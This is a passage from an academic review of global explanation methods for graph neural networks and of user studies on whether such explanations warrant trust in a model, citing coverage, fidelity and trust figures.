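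GnnXemplar's fidelity can overstate how well its descriptions explain the GNN, because the summaries given to the LLM include the classes that the GNN predicts for a node's neighbours. A description such as "most neighbours are papers on neural networks" can therefore match the GNN well by using the GNN's own output, without explaining how the GNN classified those neighbours.

GnnXemplar's explanation helped expose a mistake in a GNN trained on Questions, a network in which inactive users mostly connect to active ones. The explanation instead associated inactive users with inactive neighbours, which looked wrong. When the researchers checked the predictions, they found that the GNN was classifying the neighbours as inactive too. It had learned that connected users are alike, which is true of active users but not of inactive ones, and its precision for the inactive class was only 0.68.

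*GRAFT* gives less detail about each class but identifies the input features directly. It measures each feature's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which increases a node's features gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the effects on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e[i]=x_e[i]\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x_e,G)}{\partial x[i]}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $x_e$ contains the features of the chosen node $e$, and $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with every feature at zero. Because GRAFT averages absolute values, a word can rank high in a class's profile even if it counts strongly against the class.

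To test the profiles, the researchers gave each GNN only the 20 highest-ranked features per class. Accuracy ranged from 0.90 on a network of computer scientists to 0.11 on one of computer products, depending partly on the architecture. Accuracy was low on networks where the links matter more than the features. The best result was slightly below the 0.92 achieved using the most frequent features in each class, a baseline that ignores the model. A profile also does not assign nodes to classes by itself, so there is no list of the nodes it leaves out.

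Many profiles changed when the researchers retrained the GNN with a new random seed. On a network of physicists, two profiles of 20 features typically shared only four or five. GRAFT always gives the same profile for a fixed model, so these changes come from differences between the trained models. One architecture produced identical profiles across all seeds on Squirrel, a set of linked Wikipedia pages. But its accuracy with those features was exactly 0.20 every time, which is what a model would achieve by always guessing the same one of the five classes.

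### Edits that work for many graphs

The explanations so far describe what puts graphs in a class. Another kind describes a single edit that would move multiple graphs out of it. GlobalGCE, a method from He and colleagues, represents each such edit as a rule for replacing one subgraph with another.

GlobalGCE first uses a standard algorithm to find subgraphs that occur in many of the input graphs, and chooses a varied set of them. A neural network then proposes a replacement for each, trying to keep it similar to the original while making the model being explained predict the desired class. Finally, a greedy procedure selects a set of these replacement rules to change the prediction for as many graphs as possible. Users can discard replacements that are impossible in practice, such as those that would produce a molecule chemists can't make.

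In one test, the researchers made 1,000 small graphs, half with no cycles and half with at least one rectangle. The simplest way to move a graph from the first group to the second is to connect the two ends of a chain of four nodes. GlobalGCE found this rule, though it also added the two diagonals. The counterfactual graphs from GCFExplainer were too complicated to reveal the rule.

Coverage now means the share of graphs for which the edits produce the desired prediction. GlobalGCE covered 93.3% of graphs on AIDS, 93.1% on NCI1, 97.7% on Mutagenicity, 98.8% on ENZYMES and 72.1% on PROTEINS. GCFExplainer covered between 0.3% and 22.8%, but it ran with far fewer search steps than in its original experiments. GlobalGCE's counterfactuals were further from the original graphs. On Mutagenicity, their average distance was 25.2, compared with 5.2 for GCFExplainer and 18.3 for an adapted GNNExplainer.

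Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, build shared edits into the classifier. Their model, GCSGNN, turns each graph into a vector $h_G$ and learns a small number of edits to such vectors. Edit $i$ replaces a few chosen entries with fixed values:

$$\hat h_G^{\,i}=(I-M_iM_i^\top)h_G+M_is_i.$$

The matrix $M_i$ marks the entries to replace, and $s_i$ holds the new values. If the vector is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5) and the edit sets the second and fourth entries to 0.9 and 0, the result is (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0). A decoder turns this vector back into a graph, and the edit succeeds only if the model assigns that graph the desired class. The classifier, the edits and the decoder are trained together.

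The table compares GCSGNN with five other methods on three sets of molecules. Distance measures how much the counterfactual differs from the original, and each method's average includes only the graphs it covered. Relabelling one atom changes two entries in the encoding, so distance is not a count of edits.

| Method | AIDS coverage | AIDS distance | BZR_MD coverage | BZR_MD distance | MUTAG coverage | MUTAG distance |
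|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSGNN | 80.28% | 16.31 | 93.72% | 15.14 | 99.84% | 14.15 |
| GNNExplainer, adapted | 0% | none | 67.05% | 19.10 | 87.58% | 17.98 |
| GCFExplainer | 2.82% | 8.10 | 10.64% | 5.92 | 34.52% | 8.79 |
| RCExplainer | 0.04% | 4.69 | 59.10% | 9.75 | 26.61% | 8.65 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0% | none | 25.38% | 12.18 | 0.48% | 10.25 |
| InduCE | 0% | none | 16.54% | 4.52 | 0.65% | 5.62 |

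GCSGNN had the highest coverage on all three datasets. It left out about 20% of the undesired class on AIDS, 6% on BZR_MD and 0.16% on MUTAG. The AIDS result had a standard deviation of 12.65 percentage points between runs.

GCSGNN's edits on MUTAG were larger than those of four of the other methods. This matters because a large enough change can move almost any graph into another class without revealing what the model relied on. But the comparison is not quite fair to GCSGNN, because InduCE's average distance of 5.62 comes from the 0.65% of molecules for which it succeeded, and these may have been the easiest to change. Comparing the methods on molecules that all of them covered would be more informative, but Zheng and colleagues do not report this.

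The adapted GNNExplainer covered 87.58% of MUTAG with a separate edit for each graph. On a set of handwritten digits, it covered slightly more than GCSGNN (98.49% against 97.80%), though its edits were more than twice as large. High coverage alone therefore does not show that an explanation is general. A user would have to read a different GNNExplainer edit for each graph, whereas a few GCSGNN edits work for nearly all of them.

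GCSGNN's graphs share a change to a vector whose entries have no obvious meaning, and the same change can decode into different edits for different molecules. For the digits, the researchers found three recognisable patterns that turned wide, medium and narrow zeros into ones, but they had to look at individual examples to find them, much as a user of local explanations would. GlobalGCE's replacement rules are easier to read because they refer to parts of the graph.

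GCSGNN also cannot explain an existing model, because its edits are part of the classifier's training. The other methods in the table explained a trained GCSGNN, which had learned to respond to its own edits. Training the edits only after the classifier was finished reduced coverage more than any other variation the researchers tested. The comparison did not include GlobalGCE. Its 93.3% on AIDS is higher than GCSGNN's 80.28%, but the two figures are for different models.

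### Short explanations and single cases

One objection to all these methods is that a short general statement misdescribes some individual cases. At 72% fidelity, GraphTrail's formula would disagree with the model on about 1,200 of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity. A local explanation of the model's prediction for one of those molecules could still be accurate.

Longer explanations can reduce the problem. On Cora, GRAFT's accuracy rose from 0.58 with five features per class to 0.68 with ten and 0.79 with 20. But adding more eventually stops helping. GraphTrail's fidelity levelled off at around 50 candidate patterns on most data sets, and GCSGNN did best on BZR_MD with only two edits because further edits were redundant.

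Generalising from local explanations can also mean losing a guarantee. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) starts from local explanations, each proven sufficient to determine the prediction for one node, and combines them into rules for the whole model, a simplified type of GNN. The rules matched the model perfectly on BA-Shapes, but they are no longer proven sufficient, so their accuracy on new nodes has to be tested.

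*GRAFT* gives the usual reply that local and global methods answer different questions. A regulator may want to know whether a model relies on nitro groups in general, while a chemist may want to know why it flagged one compound. A rule that holds for 90% of molecules answers the regulator's question well, even if the chemist's compound is among the other 10%.

This reply is right about the purpose of the two kinds of explanation, but the exceptions can still do harm. They can be concentrated in one group, as with the BBBP class where LogicXGNN's rules covered less than half of the molecules, and the overall fidelity would not show this. A global explanation is much more useful if it comes with separate figures for each class and a description of the graphs it gets wrong.

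Fidelity can also overstate how well a rule explains the cases it gets right. Suppose the rule is "a nitro group makes a molecule mutagenic", and a molecule has both a nitro group and a large system of fused carbon rings. The model may classify it as mutagenic because of the rings. The rule still counts as correct because it predicts the same class, but it gives the wrong reason for the model's prediction.

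Users can check the two kinds of explanation against each other. For a new molecule, a user can compare the rule's prediction with the model's, which takes one run of the model. If the predictions differ, the user needs a local explanation. If they agree, the user can remove the nitro group and run the model again. If the model still classifies the molecule as mutagenic, something else in the molecule must be enough for that prediction, and a local explainer can look for it.

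## Whether general explanations justify trust in a model

People who compare a rule with a model's predictions, or remove a motif and rerun the model, usually want to know whether they can rely on the model. Luo and colleagues' third premise is that global explanations, unlike explanations of single instances, secure users' trust. There is a good argument that trusting a model requires general evidence. Experiments give much weaker support to the claim that general explanations lead people to trust the right models, and hardly any of those experiments involve graph neural networks.

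### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. A person can have one without the other. In one of their examples, an image network labels an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME's explanation highlights the fretboard. A user should reject that prediction, but Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the explanation increases trust in the model because the mistake was reasonable. Conversely, a chemist could accept a mutagenicity prediction that a laboratory test confirms and still not trust the model on the next compound.

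People can also trust a model that does not deserve it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, describe this with two yes-or-no functions. For a model $B$ and an explanation $E$ of it, $\mathcal{O}(E)$ is 1 if a user who sees the explanation trusts the model, and $\mathcal{O}^*(B)$ is 1 if the model really is trustworthy. The explanation is misleading if

$$\mathcal{O}(E)\neq\mathcal{O}^*(B).$$

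This covers both trusting a bad model and rejecting a good one. A questionnaire about trust measures only $\mathcal{O}(E)$. To find out whether an explanation justifies trust, researchers also need models of known quality, to check whether people trust the good ones more than the bad ones.

### Why trust in a model needs general evidence

A deployed model makes predictions about new cases. An explanation of a past prediction is informative about a future case only if the model treats the two cases alike, and that is a claim about a kind of case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a single prediction, though it gives some idea of a model's reliability, is not enough to assess the model as a whole. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, local explanations suit someone who plans to review every decision, while global ones help to check a model before it makes decisions without a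 person involved.

Accuracy on held-out data is also general evidence, but it can mislead if those data share a flaw with the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. A model that relied on the ID would score well on other patients from the same records but could fail on new ones. A local explanation that listed the ID would expose the problem. Local explanations are therefore better at justifying distrust than trust. One clearly bad reason can be enough to reject a model, or at least to delay its use until it has been checked further, but a good reason for one prediction doesn't show how the model makes others.

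A general rule can provide positive support for a model, and the amount depends on its fidelity. Let $L(F,F')$ be the share of a population on which $F$ and $F'$ give different answers. Wherever a model $f$ differs from the true labels $y$, a rule $r$ must differ from at least one of them, so

$$L(f,y)\leq L(f,r)+L(r,y).$$

If a rule matches the model on 95% of molecules and chemists know that the rule is correct for 90%, the model must be correct for at least 85%. Lakkaraju and Bastani use an inequality of this form in their proofs. Measuring how often the rule matches the model requires no labels, so a company could do it on the compounds it plans to screen. The rule's accuracy has to be determined from chemical knowledge or laboratory tests.

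This guarantee is weak when fidelity is low. GraphTrail's formula for Mutagenicity matched the model's predictions on 72% of graphs, so even if the formula were always right, it would guarantee a model accuracy of only 72%. The guarantee also covers only how often the model is right, not why. Still, an explanation subgraph for one molecule gives no such guarantee, because it makes no prediction about other molecules.

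### The source that Luo and colleagues cite

Luo and colleagues base the trust premise on the LIME paper. In that paper, Ribeiro and colleagues write that a "global perspective" is "important to ascertain trust in the model", which in context means finding out whether the model deserves trust. Luo and colleagues write that explanations with a global view "ascertain users' trust", which sounds more like producing trust than checking whether it is deserved.

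The global perspective in the LIME paper also consists of local explanations, a few of which SP-LIME selects to show the user. The paper does not compare them with a rule, a prototype or any other global explanation. The models in its experiments classified text and images, not graphs, and it left the selection of image explanations to future work. The citation therefore supports the need for general evidence but not the contrast between general and local explanations.

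Luo and colleagues measured running time and how well explanations matched known motifs, but they did not test trust. In the paper's broader impact statement, they warn that making GNNs more interpretable may cause automation bias, a tendency to rely too readily on automated decisions, and they give "undue trust" in the models as an example. By their account, then, an explanation that leads users to trust a model may not benefit them.

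### What the LIME experiments found

The question in Ribeiro and colleagues' largest experiment with people did have a right answer. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts, and the other from a cleaned version from which they had removed many of the words that would not help on other texts. To estimate real-world performance, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

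| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who judged by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would choose the wrong classifier. The participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. For six documents, they saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, each with at most six words. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

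The experiment had four conditions with 100 people each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time, and the six documents were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did much better with documents chosen by SP-LIME than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the simpler method.

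This is evidence of warranted trust, and it supports the idea that users benefit from seeing more of what a model does. But everyone in the experiment saw local explanations, so the result favours choosing local explanations carefully rather than replacing them. Picking the better of two models is also easier than deciding whether to deploy one. The cleaned classifier was right about only 69% of the web pages, compared with 50% for guessing.

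Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation to test whether selecting which explanations to show helps a user choose the better model. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. When the user saw only a few explanations, SP-LIME's selection led to the better model much more often than random selection did. However, the simulated user could recognise every artificial feature, but a chemist may not know whether to distrust an unfamiliar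 motif.

In the best-known experiment, explanations made people trust a model less. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing explanations of the ten predictions.

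| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust was justified, and the second row suggests that it happened for the right reason. Without a good classifier for comparison, though, the experiment can't rule out that explanations make people more suspicious in general. It also shows that local explanations alone can reveal a rule that a classifier applies across the whole population, at least when someone has chosen the examples well. Ten were enough for nearly everyone to notice the rule.

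### Overconfidence after local explanations

People do not always draw the right general conclusion from local explanations, and they may not notice their mistake. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this with a random forest that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Each cell's colour showed how much its value raised or lowered the predicted risk, as calculated by SHAP, a widely used local explainer based on Shapley values. Participants could also draw a new sample of requests or enter an invented one to see its prediction.

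Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also thought they understood how the features interact. The table shows the average ratings of 107 people who took part online and 40 who had a moderator with them.

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not measured |
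| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings at first, but the group's final average was lower than before they saw any. On the test, participants estimated the risk the model would predict for six loan requests, and in the other two questions they picked the request with the highest or lowest predicted risk. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants had therefore learned something from the explanations, though much less than they believed.

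Chromik and colleagues' results support Luo and colleagues' first premise, that local explanations leave people without a general picture. They are less direct evidence about trust, because the ratings were about understanding. Understanding and trust are probably related, though. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that written descriptions increased people's trust in a model partly by making them feel they understood it better. If that feeling is mistaken, the extra trust may be too. But Chromik and colleagues did not show any group a global explanation, and people might overrate their understanding of a short rule just as easily.

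### Misleading global explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model on the whole population and still mislead people about it. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in a population. The model predicts class 1 when $x_2\geq 0$, and the explanation is a rule that predicts class 1 when $x_1\geq 0$. The rule has perfect global fidelity because it agrees with the model on every instance, but it uses a feature that the model does not. Users who approve of $x_1$ but object to $x_2$ would trust the model because of the rule, but would reject it if they knew it used $x_2$.

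The same could happen with motifs. If two motifs always occur together in a data set, a rule about one has the same fidelity as the equivalent rule about the other. The two rules give different predictions only for a molecule that has one motif without the other, which the model might receive after deployment.

Real features seldom match perfectly, so a second theorem covers approximate cases. Call a model or an explanation acceptable if it uses the features that users expect and none that they object to. When the model itself is not acceptable, an acceptable explanation that users will believe exists if

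$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\leq\epsilon_+.$$

Here $L(E,B)$ is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model, and $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement that users tolerate. $\epsilon_R$ is how often the model disagrees with its best acceptable imitation, and $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by explaining that imitation in acceptable terms. If $L(E,B)$ is 1% and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_A$ are each 0.5%, the left-hand side is 2.5%. Users who are satisfied with 97% fidelity tolerate 3% disagreement, so they could receive an explanation that hides everything they would object to.

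To test this with people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two features the students wanted, and was 83% accurate.

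Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of three global explanations written as if-then rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
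| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so one person's answer could change a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between 10% and 88% is far too large to come from a single answer. All three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so the difference came from whether they mentioned race and gender, as the students also said in their comments. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

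Global explanations don't always mislead. The second explanation was as global as the others, and it led to almost the same level of distrust as the model itself. The researchers had also designed the other two to leave out race and gender, which a careful developer would not do on purpose. But when an explainer only searches for a short rule with high fidelity, nothing in the search favors the features the model uses over features correlated with them. Someone auditing a GNN therefore can't rely on the fidelity score to tell which kind an explanation uses.

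Letting people ask their own questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that could show, for example, how the model's predictions differed by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was very small, but its level of trust was close to that of the students who saw the model itself.

### Studies that include both local and global explanations

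Few experiments compare local explanations with global ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews work on whether adding global explanations to local ones is worthwhile and finds conflicting results. In some studies, the global explanations improved understanding, increased trust or kept users from trusting a model too much. In others, they only added to the workload.

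The survey relates this to the task. Global explanations helped users judge predictions when the data did not make the answer obvious, as in predicting whether someone will reoffend, but helped less when users could check a prediction by reading a text. Predicting mutagenicity seems closer to the first case, since a chemist can look for known toxicophores in a new compound but can't see whether it causes mutations. If so, the survey gives some support to Luo and colleagues' premise for molecules, though it does not show how large the benefit would be.

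In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust better models more. Their 196 participants compared models that classify handwritten digits. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw a map of the whole data set that marked uncertain predictions, with a few sample images beside it. Everyone first judged two models by their accuracy figures alone and rightly gave more trust to the one whose accuracy held up better on a second set of data. The group with the maps then compared two models with equal accuracy, one of which had far more uncertain predictions. They trusted the more certain model more, rating it 2.91 on average against 3.51 for the other, on a six-point scale where 1 meant the most trust.

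The maps thus helped people tell apart two models that the accuracy figures could not distinguish. However, participants were no more satisfied with the maps than with the plain figures, and did not rate them as significantly more trustworthy. The maps also combined global and local information. When asked what had decided their judgement, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual images. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of information helped more. A map of uncertainty also does not describe the rule that a model follows.

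Truss and colleagues' experiment used charts of both local and global explanations. A language model wrote a description of each chart, and 128 people rated the charts with and without the descriptions. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. The increase was about the same for local and global explanations. The ratings measured how people felt, not whether the models deserved the extra trust. The result does show that good prose can increase trust without any change to the model or the explanation method.

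Some explanations fall between a statement about one instance and a statement about a population. A counterfactual explanation can name a single value that would change the prediction, such as an income of exactly €3,000, or a range, such as any income from €3,000 to €4,000. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares the two by how often people relied on an AI's advice. Only the ranges increased reliance significantly compared with no explanation. The single values had a similar but weaker effect, so the results do not establish a difference between the two. The benefit disappeared when participants could not see key features. In that case, even people without explanations relied on the AI most of the time, so reliance can be high for reasons unrelated to understanding.

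### User studies of explanations for graph neural networks

The largest of the GNN user studies considered here evaluated GnnXemplar, which explains each class of nodes with a written rule. Armgaan and colleagues recruited 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least a basic knowledge of machine learning. Some did research on graphs. Each person answered the question "Which global explanation do you prefer?" five times, each time comparing two explanations of how a GNN recognises a class, one as text and one as a picture of a subgraph.

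Participants chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, although the appendix lists only 275 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 participants chose it more often than the picture. On each of the five questions, between 36 and 43 participants chose the text. The vote was closest for a subgraph that the researchers had kept small and simple to check that people were not choosing text automatically. To make the comparison fair, they also left node features out of the text, because a picture cannot easily show hundreds of feature values.

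The study measured which of two explanations participants preferred. The instructions asked them to weigh four considerations in giving a single answer, one of which was which explanation they would choose if they had to rely on one to "understand or trust" the model. Participants did not have to predict what the GNN would do or decide whether to deploy it. Both explanations were global, so the result does not show whether global explanations lead to more trust than local ones.

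Other studies on GNNs compare local explanations with each other. *GraphXAIN* (2024) describes a survey in which 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners judged GNNExplainer's subgraphs, written accounts of the same kind of prediction, and the two together. In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the researchers acted as the expert judges and rated two methods' explanations for ten nodes, without knowing which method had produced each one. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports from practical experience that end users usually find subgraph explanations hard to understand. This difficulty would limit any trust based on subgraphs, whether they describe one prediction or a whole class.

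A better test of understanding is to have people predict the model's output, which researchers call forward simulation. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) uses this test for GNNs, with small subgraphs as explanations of single nodes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) applies it to an AI that classifies time series and varies how much of the highlighted region is correct, from 100% down to 55%. The same design would suit explanations of GNNs. If people predicted the model's output equally well from poor and good explanations, their trust could not depend on the quality of the explanations. This matters because, as Bahi points out, nobody yet knows how to judge whether an explanation is faithful to a GNN's reasoning or merely plausible to a person. Bahi therefore considers explanations only a partial answer to the demand for trust.

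The clearest example of a global explanation changing how much trust in a GNN is justified comes from a case study, not an experiment with users. GnnXemplar produced an odd rule for inactive users in the Questions network, which gave Armgaan and colleagues reason to doubt how the GNN handled that whole class. They confirmed the doubt by drawing the neighborhoods of individual inactive users twice, first with the true labels and then with the GNN's predictions.
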